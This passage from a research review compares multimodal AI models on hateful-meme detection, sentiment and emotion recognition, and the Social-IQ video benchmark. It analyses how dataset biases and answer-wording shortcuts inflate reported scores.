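LXMERT came last of the three, but the comparison may be unfair. Facebook had already fine-tuned Zhong's versions of ViLBERT and VisualBERT on the memes, while the LXMERT entry gives only the model's name. Another participant, Sandulescu (2020), fine-tuned LXMERT in *Detecting Hateful Memes Using a Multimodal Deep Ensemble*, found that it performed poorly and left it out of his later experiments. He got his best results from single-stream models pretrained on web captions, which were not part of LXMERT's training. The choice of data can't be the whole explanation, because the best version of VisualBERT was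 trained on COCO, as LXMERT was.

Combining text and image inside the network clearly helped. When Kiela and colleagues averaged the outputs of a text model and an image model, the AUROC was 0.693, about the same as with text alone. VisualBERT reached 0.744 even without joint pretraining, starting from a language model and an object detector that had been trained separately.

Joint pretraining on pictures and captions added very little. It raised VisualBERT from 0.744 to 0.754 and ViLBERT from 0.733 to 0.745, and repeated runs of the same model often varied by that much. On NLVR2, by contrast, pretraining raised LXMERT's accuracy from chance level to 75%. Learning to match words with the objects they name is evidently good preparation for comparing photographs, but not for recognising insults.

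A gain of 0.01 in AUROC means little on this test, as an experiment by Li, Zhang and Huang shows. They added 100 properly labelled memes to the training data, plus 1,147 images found with searches such as "sarcasm memes". They labelled each of these images hateful if it contained text and harmless if it didn't. Many of those labels must have been wrong, since most sarcasm isn't hate speech, but VisualBERT's AUROC still rose from 0.732 to 0.744.

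### What the winners added

The prize-winning systems were ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. The table gives their results in the final phase of the competition.

| System | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Zhu, first prize | 0.845 | not reported |
| Niklas Muennighoff, second prize | 0.825 | 75.4% |
| Vlad Sandulescu, fifth prize | 0.794 | 74.3% |
| People | 0.827 | 84.7% |

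The best systems matched people on AUROC but were about nine points behind on accuracy. Muennighoff (2020) explains in *Vilio* that he optimised his system to rank memes, whereas people are better at giving a yes-or-no answer than a probability. A moderator has to decide whether to remove a meme, so accuracy is the more relevant comparison. The people were trained annotators, not experts, and the organisers suggested that real human performance might be closer to 100%.

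The final test was especially hard for these models because, according to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the organisers had added harmless memes that VisualBERT had misjudged. Muennighoff's system combined 19 trained models of types such as UNITER and VisualBERT. It did not use LXMERT's cross-attention layers, although he attached LXMERT's small output classifier to two of the models. The strongest single model, at 0.806, was ERNIE-ViL, a two-stream relative of ViLBERT whose pretraining emphasised objects, their attributes and their relationships. Its smaller version scored 0.770, below UNITER's 0.787, so this kind of pretraining was not enough to outperform UNITER.

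Memes refer to celebrities, news and historical events, while the usual training pictures show everyday objects with simple descriptions. To try to fill this gap, Ron Zhu (2020), in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain*, ran each image through a Google service that identifies "web entities", the people, things and events associated with an image online. He also used a face classifier to label the race and gender of the people in it, because almost half of the hateful memes concerned race or ethnicity and a few thousand examples were too few to teach the model such distinctions. The model received these labels as extra words, each linked to the relevant part of the picture.

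The labels clearly improved the results of VL-BERT and ERNIE-ViL, but gave UNITER little or no benefit. Zhu suggests that UNITER had no explicit way to link the new words to the image, or that it was weaker at processing language. He also thinks the labels solved only half the problem. A name such as "Anne Frank" identifies the person in the picture, but recognizing why a joke about her is hateful also requires knowledge of what happened to her.

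A model needs to know which group a meme targets, but race labels may also lead it to treat pictures of certain groups as suspicious in themselves. The harmless twins discourage this in training, though only for the pictures and captions the annotators thought of.

For UNITER, Zhu took a simpler approach, starting from its pretrained matching task and treating "match" as harmless and "mismatch" as hateful. This raised the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.778, because a caption that just describes its picture is usually innocent. The snail and the "fastest runner" would count as a mismatch, but so would many harmless jokes.

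Sandulescu gave his models an automatically generated description of the picture in addition to the meme's own text. In the first phase of the competition, this raised UNITER's AUROC from 0.741 to 0.753 but slightly lowered its accuracy, and it didn't help the other models.

### A high score without reading the memes

The harmless twins were meant to prevent shortcuts, but they created a new one. Zhong noticed that many memes came in groups of three, where one meme shared its picture with the second and its text with the third. In the example, the insult shares its snail picture with the remark about the weather and its caption with the compliment. The meme that shared something with both others was almost always the hateful one. This rule was about 98% accurate on such groups in the validation set, and the groups made up around 40% of the validation and test memes.

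Zhong used the rule to label groups in the test set, then added them to the training data. For memes that came in pairs, he marked as hateful whichever one the model scored higher. The resulting system had an AUROC of 0.923 and an accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 84.7% for people. In his paper, Zhong calls it the winning solution, but Ron Zhu's system won first prize. Zhong doubts that the rules would be practical in the real world, where a hateful post doesn't come with two harmless variants.

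### Memes from outside the challenge

Moderators need a system that works on memes people actually post. In *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) trained a UNITER model on Facebook's memes, using Muennighoff's settings, and tested it on 1,751 memes from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation. The model's AUROC was 0.56, close to guessing. It caught only 24% of the hateful memes, and 46% of the memes it flagged were harmless.

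The same kind of model caught 93% of the hateful memes and reached an AUROC of 0.99 when it was trained on about 2,000 memes from 4chan and tested on 400 others from the same board. So the design could handle these memes, but what the model had learned from Facebook's collection didn't transfer to them.

The 0.99 doesn't show that the model understood 4chan's memes either. This test had no harmless twins, and memes on one board reuse the same characters and words, which the model may have learned to recognise. Jennifer and colleagues report that their classifiers tended to mark memes containing terms such as "Jew" as hateful even when the context was innocent. A moderation system with this tendency would remove posts by and about the people it is supposed to protect.

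Newer models have the same difficulty. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) reports that a LLaVA model fine-tuned on the Facebook memes failed to generalise to political memes about COVID-19. The paper proposes a two-stage fine-tuning method that transfers better to unfamiliar datasets.

### Multimodal language models on the same memes

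A multimodal language model is trained on far more text about history, politics and prejudice than LXMERT was, so it should have much of the knowledge that Zhu had to add. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, on the Facebook memes in several ways.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
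| Explanations and labels together | 72.0% |
| Labels only | 75.6% |
| Labels, then uncertain cases | 80.4% |
| Background knowledge, then labels | 81.9% |
| Background knowledge, then labels, then uncertain cases | 83.5% |

Without training on memes, the model did about as well as the text-only baseline that Facebook fine-tuned in 2020, which scored 62.8%. With labels alone, it matched Muennighoff's ensemble of much smaller models. Apparently, either the model's general knowledge from text was not enough, or the model didn't use it when judging a meme.

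The background stage was meant to fix this. For each training meme, an automated pipeline searched Wikipedia and wrote an explanation of what the text and picture conveyed, separately and together. The model learned to produce these explanations before it learned to classify memes. Adding this stage raised accuracy by 6.3 points over training on labels alone, which supports Zhu's view that missing knowledge was a large part of the problem. But the pipeline was given the correct label and the target of each attack, and the model learned to state them too. Some of the gain may come from more detailed labelling rather than from Wikipedia.

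The final 83.5% is close to the 84.7% that trained annotators achieved. Three students with experience of annotating hateful memes rated the soundness of the model's explanations at 3.67 out of 5, up from 2.14 for the untrained model. But the model was less accurate when it learned to write explanations and labels together than when it learned the labels alone.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Xu and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because safety filters might block the models' answers to very hateful memes. They did include another team's result for a Qwen model about ten times larger. It reached 75.8% with an elaborate procedure but no fine-tuning, so training on the task made more difference than size on this test.

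### Surrounding posts

A meme that is harmless by itself can be hateful in the post that carries it. Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, collected 2,455 memes with their posts from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo. They tested eight models without fine-tuning, first on the meme alone and then with the post. The table shows results for four of the models. Labeling every meme hateful would score 53.7%.

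| Model | Meme only | Meme and post |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.3% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 85.5% |
| Gemini-3 | 67.0% | 73.4% |

The extra context did not help for three of the four. It did more harm when the models had to classify the kind of hate in a meme, such as racial or religious, and six of the eight models got worse. A person would normally expect the post to make the meme's meaning clearer.

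The ranking of the models is less trustworthy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was one of three models that produced the initial labels, which people then checked, so its 90.3% partly measures agreement with itself. Google's Gemini-3 rarely flagged a harmless meme but missed many hateful ones. On Weibo, even when it was given the posts, everything it flagged was hateful, but it found only 17% of the hateful memes. Xing and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Their definition of hate may also have contributed, because it includes hostility over politics, which made up about a quarter of the hateful examples. Facebook's definition doesn't cover political views, and a model that follows a similar definition wouldn't flag those memes.

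### Other languages and cultures

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested seven general models on memes made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects missed cases and false alarms and weights each class equally. Gemini-2.5-Flash did best overall, averaging 0.66 when prompted in English without examples. Its scores ranged from 0.61 in Bengali to 0.76 in Arabic, but the collections differ in difficulty and in their share of hateful memes, so the higher Arabic score doesn't mean that it understands Arabic memes best.

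They also fine-tuned specialised models, each on one language. These models did well on memes in related languages, for example when a model trained on Spanish classified Italian memes, but did far worse than the general models on memes in distant languages.

Platforms often translate a post into English before checking it. When Wang and colleagues machine-translated the captions, scores fell for every model. The words inside the pictures stayed in the original language, so part of the drop may come from mixing languages. But translation itself can also change a verdict. In one Arabic meme, someone tells a partner during a quarrel, "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers read this as harmless exaggeration, close to "you've put me off dating", but the model flagged the literal English version as hatred of women. Even translations that people rate highly can mislead a moderation system. Native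 speakers gave a sample of the Arabic-to-English translations 3.75 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

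## Cross-attention trained on faces, voices and speech

The weakness of LXMERT and the meme models on social tasks could come from cross-attention itself, or from training on still pictures and text, without voices or movement. Training cross-attention on recordings of people talking is one way to separate these explanations. *Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) took this approach two months before LXMERT appeared. Its Multimodal Transformer (MulT) uses a speaker's words, facial movements and voice to predict the sentiment or emotion the speaker expresses.

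### Three streams, six directions

MulT represents each word by a ready-made embedding of 300 numbers. One program measures 35 action units, which are movements of particular facial muscles, 15 times a second. Another computes 74 numbers describing the voice, such as pitch, at a similar rate. A small network layer then blends each item in these three streams with its immediate neighbours and converts it to 40 numbers, so that the model can compare items from different streams.

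Each pair of streams has two cross-attention modules, one for each direction, so the three streams (words, face and voice) need six. When words attend to the face, the face supplies the keys and values, as the image regions do in LXMERT.

Suppose someone speaks six words in three seconds. The face stream then has 45 steps, and the softmax produces a 6 × 45 table of weights. The output has six rows, one for each word, so the model can add it to the words' embeddings. The two streams can have different lengths, and no one has to match moments of the face to words beforehand.

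Most earlier models needed that information. Researchers used software to find the start and end of each word, then averaged the face and voice measurements over that interval. If a reviewer says "It was interesting, I suppose" and grimaces on the last word, this procedure attaches the grimace to "suppose". MulT can use the grimace directly when it processes "interesting". Tsai and colleagues point out that alignment is a special case of cross-attention, in which all of a word's attention weight falls on its own interval.

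Each cross-attention module in MulT has four layers. Every layer uses the same early face and voice features, whereas the region embeddings that the words attend to in LXMERT change from layer to layer. MulT then combines the two results for each stream, applies self-attention over time, and predicts from the last time step of each stream.

MulT has about 200,000 parameters, roughly one nine-hundredth as many as LXMERT. Only its word embeddings were pretrained, and the rest of the model learned only from clips that people had labelled for sentiment or emotion. Its input includes the voice and timing that LXMERT lacked, but no objects, background or second person.

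### The recordings and the scores

CMU-MOSI contains 2,199 clips, each about a sentence long, of single speakers giving opinions. CMU-MOSEI is about ten times larger, with over 1,000 speakers. Annotators scored each clip from −3 (strongly negative) to 3 (strongly positive). IEMOCAP contains about 12 hours of conversations between pairs of speakers, partly acted and partly spontaneous, with emotion labels. Even in these conversations, the model judges one person's emotion in one utterance, so none of these tests measures whether it understands how two people relate to each other.

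The table gives the percentage of correct decisions about whether sentiment was positive or negative in the two sentiment collections, and whether each emotion was present in IEMOCAP. "Aligned" means researchers had already matched the face and voice measurements to the words.

| Test | Best other model, aligned | MulT, aligned | Best other model, unaligned | MulT, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
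| CMU-MOSI | 79.3 | 83.0 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 80.6 | 82.5 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| IEMOCAP, happy | 90.2 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 84.8 |
| IEMOCAP, sad | 88.4 | 86.7 | 72.9 | 77.7 |
| IEMOCAP, angry | 87.5 | 87.4 | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| IEMOCAP, neutral | 72.1 | 72.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 |

MulT beat the best earlier models by two to four points on sentiment. On aligned emotion recordings, it was about level with them or slightly behind.

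The IEMOCAP figures are less impressive than they look, because each emotion is absent from most clips. *Is Cross-Attention Preferable to Self-Attention for Multi-Modal Emotion Recognition?* (Rajan, Brutti and Cavallaro, 2022) uses a version of the dataset in which 595 of the 4,490 clips with these four labels are happy. Always answering "not happy" would therefore be right 87% of the time, and always answering "not angry" would be right 75% of the time. If MulT's test set had similar proportions, its unaligned scores for happiness and anger were slightly below what a model could get by always answering "no".

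### Most of the score comes from the words

Tsai and colleagues also trained versions of the model that used only one stream, and versions that combined the streams more simply. These are the results on unaligned CMU-MOSEI. The correlation is between the model's sentiment scores and the annotators'.

| Version | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 65.6 | 0.31 |
| Face only | 66.4 | 0.34 |
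| Words only | 77.4 | 0.63 |
| All three, combined at the end | 78.6 | 0.66 |
| All three, merged attention | 78.9 | 0.65 |
| All three, MulT | 81.6 | 0.69 |

Adding the face and the voice to the words raised accuracy by 4.2 points. Merged attention accounted for 1.5 of those points, and cross-attention added the other 2.7. Accuracy was 80.1% with only the two modules in which words draw on the face and the voice.

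Rajan and colleagues found no such advantage for cross-attention. They built two small models to classify IEMOCAP clips into seven emotions. In one, each of the three streams drew on the other two through cross-attention. In the other, each stream used only self-attention, and the model combined their summaries at the end. Over 50 training runs each, the cross-attention model averaged 57.8% and the self-attention model 58.7%. Every statistically significant difference favoured self-attention, but they were small. A model with both kinds of attention did no better.

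This contrasts with DeepMind's retrieval experiment, where removing the exchange between text and image lowered the score by 25 points. A likely reason is that matching a caption to a photograph requires checking the words against the picture, whereas a model can often recognise anger by adding up separate clues, such as a harsh word, a loud voice and a frown. Irony does depend on a mismatch between the words and how someone says them, but the clips may include too little irony for this to show in the average score.

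*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) is more favourable to cross-attention, based on maps of what the model attends to. In one sentence, cross-attention made "sad" the most prominent word, while self-attention gave it much less weight. Tsai and colleagues show a similar map that links "disappointing" to a sharp change of expression. These examples suggest cross-attention can find meaningful links between words and faces, but they don't show how often those links change the model's answer.

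Another way to measure how much the words contribute is to damage a trained model's input. In *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022) tested MulT and four other models by replacing the language embeddings with zeros in 30% of the test clips. They measured the change in F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. MulT's F1 fell by 12.2 points from 82.3 on CMU-MOSI, and by 6.6 points on CMU-MOSEI. The other models lost between 8 and 12 points. Because 70% of the clips were intact, the CMU-MOSI loss corresponds to roughly 40 points on the damaged clips, which puts MulT at or below chance on them. In one of the other models, removing the face or the voice from every clip made no significant difference.

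Part of the loss might have occurred because the models weren't trained on such input. To check this, Hazarika and colleagues retrained them with some of the language missing or noisy. Noise then affected MulT much less, and on CMU-MOSEI it no longer lowered performance. When words were missing, MulT still lost 9.6 points on CMU-MOSI and 7.0 on CMU-MOSEI, so the face and voice couldn't make up for most of the loss.

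### Is it the model or the recordings?

Better language models have widened the gap. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (2025) reports a model that, given only the words, assigned 50.4% of CMU-MOSI clips to the correct one of seven sentiment classes, compared with 40.0% for MulT using all three streams. The newer model with words alone also outperformed MulT with all three streams on CMU-MOSEI.

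*Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) tested whether richer visual input would help more than MulT's crude face measurements, using a current language model that takes in video and sound directly. On CMU-MOSI, adding video and sound to the words slightly increased the error in predicting how strong the sentiment was, although video helped a little in telling positive from negative. The paper attributes this to the dataset, because people giving opinions tend to say what they think.

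CH-SIMS, a Chinese collection of 2,281 clips from films, television dramas and variety shows, supports that explanation. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) cites a relative gap of 22% between text and the other two streams on CMU-MOSEI, but under 4% between the streams on CH-SIMS. In *Learning Shared Sentiment Prototypes for Adaptive Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a words-only model came close to the full one on the English collections. On CH-SIMS, which scores sentiment from −1 to 1, its average error was 0.441, against 0.405 for the full model. Removing only the video raised the full model's error to 0.436, so most of its advantage over the words-only model came from the video, though text was still the most useful stream.

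The comparison is imperfect because researchers usually describe the faces in CH-SIMS with 709 numbers, including gaze, and those in CMU-MOSEI with 35. But Rajan and colleagues' results on IEMOCAP support the same conclusion. Their words-only model scored 47.4%, their face-only model scored 45.4%, and a model using both reached about 57%. The face adds much more when people act out emotions in conversation than when they explain an opinion.

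Cross-attention can use faces and voices if they improve the model's predictions, but they add little in the best-known datasets, where a model can get most of the answers from a transcript. Results on these datasets are therefore poor evidence of social perception.

### Pooling thirteen collections

More varied training data might produce a more general skill. *Human Behavior Atlas* (Ong, Dai and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 collections into 101,964 examples covering ten tasks. The collections include CMU-MOSEI, scenes from the television series *Friends*, acted emotional speech, TED talks labelled for humour, sarcastic lines from sitcoms, mime performances and interviews about depression. They also include questions about people's intentions and the Social-IQ 2.0 questions about social videos.

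They used this material to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an openly available model that takes in text, video and sound. In *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, Liang (2024) says that many of today's multimodal models build on cross-modal attention and MulT, which Liang co-wrote. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, however, puts words, sounds and images in one sequence, so it links them through merged attention.

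To measure transfer, the researchers left four collections out of the pooled training and then fine-tuned the model briefly on each. They fine-tuned the original Qwen model the same way for comparison. All scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Collection left out | Qwen, no fine-tuning | Qwen, fine-tuned | Pooled model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (CMU-MOSEI) | 0.602 | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Emotion (*Friends*) | 0.661 | 0.684 | 0.711 |
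| Depression | 0.636 | 0.579 | 0.749 |
| Sarcasm | 0.656 | 0.473 | 0.658 |

Sentiment transferred well, and emotion slightly. The depression result looks good, but the test has only 47 interviews. Sarcasm was the only task entirely absent from the pooled training. The untouched Qwen model scored 0.656 on it. Brief fine-tuning lowered this to 0.473, with the model answering "no sarcasm" 93% of the time. Pooled training mainly prevented this damage, giving a score of 0.658, though the paper presents the rise from 0.473 as evidence that the model can adapt to new kinds of behaviour.

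The team then added measurements of faces, body poses and voices, much like MulT's inputs, through a small extra network. This raised the sarcasm score from 0.62 to 0.80 and the humour score from 0.53 to 0.64. But it lowered accuracy on the Social-IQ questions from 26% to 20%, and on the questions about intentions from 26% to 18%. The extra network received only the average and spread of each measurement over the whole clip, which may be enough to detect a mocking tone but doesn't show who smiled at whom, or when.

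In *OmniSapiens*, Ong, Boughorbel and colleagues (2026) improved on these results with a successor model. They trained it on the same pooled data using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and adjusted the rewards so that no task dominated the training. The results are percentages, and the measures differ from row to row.

| Task | Qwen | OmniSapiens-7B 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
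| Emotion | 58.3 | 76.6 |
| Sentiment | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| Sarcasm | 65.6 | 70.6 |
| Intentions | 25.4 | 50.5 |
| Mime | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| Social-IQ 2.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |

The model got much better at naming emotions but no better at answering questions about social situations. The data may not be the only obstacle, because other reinforcement learning methods raised the Social-IQ score to about 30%. That is still a small gain for a model trained on more than 5,000 such questions.

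Accuracy on intentions doubled, which is the best sign of progress in mental-state inference, but the model may have learned partly what kind of answer the grader accepts. The grader was another language model, which was told for this task to accept any plausible interpretation that captured the core intent and roughly agreed with the reference answer. It is also unclear how much the model used the video, because neither paper gives a text-only baseline for these questions.

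OmniSapiens also did better than Qwen on five collections that neither model had trained on. It scored 72.1% on recognising emotion in IEMOCAP's speech, compared with Qwen's 53.5%, so the skill isn't tied to the recordings used in training. Its lowest score was 39.9%, on detecting autism-related behaviour, where Qwen scored 25.7%.

### Whose feelings do the labels record?

In most of these collections, the labels record which emotion observers perceived. Three annotators voted on each IEMOCAP utterance. For one set of acted speech, 2,443 people judged which emotion they heard. In another, two actresses spoke words in a chosen emotion, and that emotion became the label regardless of what they felt. A model that scores well has learned to match observers' judgments or recognise acted emotions.

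*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) draws on the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs's distinction between emotional states, our concepts of emotion, and the experiences people report. Researchers disagree about how closely these match. Paul Ekman holds that a few basic emotions have characteristic facial expressions in many cultures. If so, a careful observer of the face should often identify the emotion correctly. Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that people construct emotions from general bodily feelings and learned concepts, and that the same sensations can count as anxiety in one situation and excitement in another. An observer who knows little about the situation could then easily misname the emotion.

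The objection matters little for some purposes. A company that wants to know whether a video review is favourable needs the opinion the reviewer expressed. Similarly, a robot that has to notice when someone looks upset needs to recognise displayed emotion. This is a form of social perception, and agreement with observers is a reasonable measure of it.

The objection is much stronger against claims that a model infers mental states. Suppose a patient smiles and tells a care robot that she is fine, although she is frightened. If annotators label such moments "happy", a model trained on those labels learns to make the same mistake and is scored as correct when it does. Observers' labels may also exaggerate the importance of words, because the annotators heard what the speakers said and may have relied on it.

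A few of the pooled collections avoid this problem. One contains interviews with Chinese schoolchildren, whose anxiety and depression labels come from standard psychological questionnaires. OmniSapiens scored 92.0% on anxiety, compared with Qwen's 79.3%, so models can learn to predict something closer to what people report about themselves. But OmniSapiens received only the transcripts, and the children may have described their worries openly. It's unknown whether a model could detect a feeling that someone was hiding. Testing that would require recordings in which the speakers' own reports differ from what observers see.

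## Social-IQ: questions about social videos that can often be answered without the video

The sentiment and emotion collections mostly record how one speaker comes across, and the transcript alone often gives the answer. Social-IQ comes closer to what people usually mean by social understanding. Its questions are about videos of people interacting, such as why someone acted as they did or how two people feel about each other. It became the main test of social understanding for models that take in video. A series of studies then showed that models could answer many of the questions without the video, and could answer some without seeing the question either.

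### How the test works

For *Social-IQ*, Zadeh, Chan and colleagues (2019) chose 1,250 YouTube videos, each with about a minute of annotated footage. Fifty trained students at Carnegie Mellon University spent 14 months writing and checking six questions per video, 7,500 in all. Each question has four right answers and three wrong ones. There are several right answers because people describe the same situation in different ways.

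The students had to ask about people and could not ask about plain actions. For example, they could ask "Is the man lifting the box under pressure?" but not "What is the man picking up?" About 60% of the questions begin with "why" or "how".

In one video, a woman accuses a man of not doing what he promised and interrupts him when he tries to explain. One question is how the other man, whom she isn't blaming, responds. The candidate answers include "He doesn't want to pick a side" and a statement that he supports the woman. To answer, a viewer has to work out who is blaming whom, find the other man and interpret his behaviour, which takes both social perception and mental-state inference. Other questions depend more on perception, such as whether the people in a group are friendly towards each other, or on inference about beliefs, such as whether a man thinks one of two arguing women is innocent.

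Zadeh and colleagues reported results in two-way and four-way formats. To check whether the wording gave away the answers, they also trained simple networks on the questions and answers alone, then added one other input at a time. The scores are percentages.

| Input | Two-way | Four-way |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Question and answers | 57.0 | 28.6 |
| Question, answers and transcript | 57.9 | 29.4 |
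| Question, answers and sound | 57.2 | 29.6 |
| Question, answers and images | 63.9 | 32.6 |
| Best model, all inputs | 64.8 | 34.1 |
| People | 95.1 | not reported |

These results made Social-IQ look like a sound test. Wording helped models only a little, images helped them most, and people scored 30 points higher than the best model. Zadeh and colleagues concluded that the questions and answers contained minimal bias.

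That conclusion rested on a weak check, because the networks were LSTMs, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. Their low scores show that they found no strong pattern in the wording, but a better language model might.

The two-way scores are also hard to interpret. Zadeh and colleagues describe the task as judging whether a single answer is right. Four out of every seven answers are right, so a model that accepted every answer would score 57.1%, almost exactly what the network scored on questions and answers alone. Some later papers describe the task as choosing between one right and one wrong answer, for which guessing scores 50%. Depending on the format, a score in the high fifties could therefore be no better than accepting every answer or several points better than guessing.

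### An early best of 69%, and no result for LXMERT

Kumar, Mittal and Manocha (2020), in *MCQA*, raised the best score to 68.8% two-way and 38.3% four-way. Their network uses co-attention, as LXMERT does. It first relates the transcript, sound and images to one another, then relates the result to the question and answer. Unlike LXMERT, it is built from LSTMs rather than transformer layers and was not jointly pretrained on pictures and sentences. Removing the co-attention among transcript, sound and images lowered the two-way score by only 1.9 points, to 66.9%, and removing the step that relates them to the question lowered it by only 1.4 points, to 67.4%.

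Dividing a video into speaking turns gave a similar gain. *Face-to-Face Contrastive Learning for Social Intelligence Question-Answering* (Wilf, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a network that first summarises the words, images and sound within each turn and then relates the turns to one another. The network scored 72.0%, compared with 70.7% for a version that processed the whole video at once.

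LXMERT appears to have no published result on Social-IQ. Most systems tested on Social-IQ take in more than LXMERT can. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe one that adds facts a language model has generated from the transcript. To test LXMERT, researchers would have had to run it on separate frames and combine the results, much as Tan and Bansal did with NLVR2's pairs of photographs, and it would still have had no sound. Even a good score would have been hard to interpret, because researchers found that Social-IQ's questions can often be answered without the video.

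### Right answers have a positive tone

In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) measured how much a trained model relies on each of its inputs. They shuffled one input among the test examples and left the others in place, so a model might receive a question and answer about an argument with footage of a birthday party. If its accuracy stays the same, it wasn't using the footage. Unlike replacing an input with zeros, shuffling gives the model the kind of data it saw in training.

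To compare different tests, Gat and colleagues divide the loss of accuracy by the largest possible gain over always giving the most common answer:

$$P_M=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{accuracy with input } M \text{ shuffled}}{1-\text{accuracy of the most common answer}}$$

They reproduced the best model from the original Social-IQ paper and built an improved one. The table gives the accuracy of both in the format where the model judges a single answer. Always giving the most common verdict scores 57.1% in this format.

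| Shuffled input | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| Video | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| Question | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Answer | 56.7 | 57.1 |

Shuffling the answers lowered the original model's performance by 8.1 points out of a possible 42.9, a score of 19%. Shuffling the video gave a score of only 2.5%. Shuffling the questions made even less difference, so the model was mostly judging whether an answer sounded right, whatever the question was.

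Gat and colleagues then trained a classifier on the answers alone. It scored 68.65%, higher than either of their models that used all the inputs. That is about the same as Kumar and colleagues' 68.8%, although the formats may differ.

This was partly because right answers tended to be positive, such as "The boy feels excited", and wrong ones negative, such as two people feeling uncomfortable around each other. An off-the-shelf program that labels text as positive or negative scored 66.7% without any training on Social-IQ. This pattern likely comes in part from how the students wrote wrong answers. If a boy in a video looks happy, the easiest false answer is that he is sad or annoyed, so a collection with many cheerful scenes will end up with many negative wrong answers.

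This doesn't fit easily with an observation by Kumar and colleagues that their model and the earlier best one both did better on questions and answers without emotional words. They give no figures, so it's hard to tell how much this matters. The two models may not have learned the sentiment pattern, or emotional questions may be harder in other ways.

Gat and colleagues applied their measure to LXMERT on VQA, not Social-IQ. Its accuracy fell from 69.0% to 36.5% when they shuffled the pictures, only five points above the score for always giving the most common answer. On yes-or-no questions it fell from 85.3% to 64.6%. LXMERT therefore relied heavily on the picture when the questions required it. But if someone fine-tuned it on Social-IQ, it could probably also learn the sentiment pattern and reach an accuracy in the high sixties without learning anything from the people in the video.

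### A perfect score from the answers alone

*DeSIQ* (Guo, Li and Haffari, 2023) found a much stronger pattern. T5-small, a small language model, scored 100% in both the two-way and four-way formats after training on the answers alone.

They also tested Social-IQ 2.0, a revised version from 2023. It has 1,132 videos and 7,102 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. Nearly half of the videos come from the first version, but almost all of the questions and answers are new. T5-small scored 63.4% on this version when given only the answer choices, while guessing would score 25%.

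To find out what the model had learned, Guo and colleagues swapped answers between questions in the test data and left the trained model unchanged.

| Change to the test | Version 1, two-way | Version 1, four-way | Version 2, four-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | 63.4 |
| Wrong answers replaced by wrong answers to other questions | 97.4 | 100.0 | 59.7 |
| Wrong answers replaced by right answers to other questions | 50.2 | 25.0 | 24.7 |
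| Right answer replaced by a wrong answer to another question | 49.9 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Right answer replaced by a right answer to another question | 97.3 | 100 | 62.4 |

The last row is the most revealing because the right answer has been replaced with the right answer to a different question, and the model still picks it. For example, if a question asks why a woman looks upset, the model picks "by hugging for a long time", which belongs to a question about two men, because it looks like other right answers. When every option is a right answer to some question, as in the third row, the model can only guess. It had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones as two kinds of text, regardless of the question.

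The 100% score may not come from wording alone. A sentiment program scores 66.7% and people who watch the videos score 95%, so it would be surprising if ordinary wording revealed every answer. Guo and colleagues didn't have the raw data for the first version, so they used ready-made numerical features. Some difference in how those features were prepared for right and wrong answers could have made the task even easier, and the paper doesn't rule this out. The 63.4% score on the second version may be a better guide to how much real wording reveals.

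### Repairing the wrong answers

Guo and colleagues corrected Social-IQ by applying the change in the third row of the table. In their version, DeSIQ, every wrong option in the training and test data is a right answer to another question. For the first version of Social-IQ, they made one set with wrong options from other videos and a harder set with wrong options from the same video. For Social-IQ 2.0, they took the wrong options from other videos.

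They also changed the model to process all the inputs as one sequence, and tested it on the corrected Social-IQ 2.0 with different inputs.

| Input | Four-way accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers | 28.1 |
| Question and answers | 57.2 |
| Question, answers and transcript | 52.0 |
| Question, answers and images | 68.9 |
| Question, answers and sound | 74.1 |
| All of them | 37.7 |

After the repair, the model scored close to chance when given only the answers. When it was also given the question, it reached 57.2%, still without the video. This isn't surprising, because if the question is how a clown annoyed a woman, an answer that was right for a video about a card game is easy to reject.

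The images added almost 12 points and the sound almost 17. On the uncorrected data, adding images had lowered the score slightly. The model had changed as well as the data. The earlier design, which processes each input separately, scored between 22% and 28% on the corrected data with every combination of inputs that Guo and colleagues tried. So the improvement required both the cleaner data and a design that could relate the answers to the question and the video.

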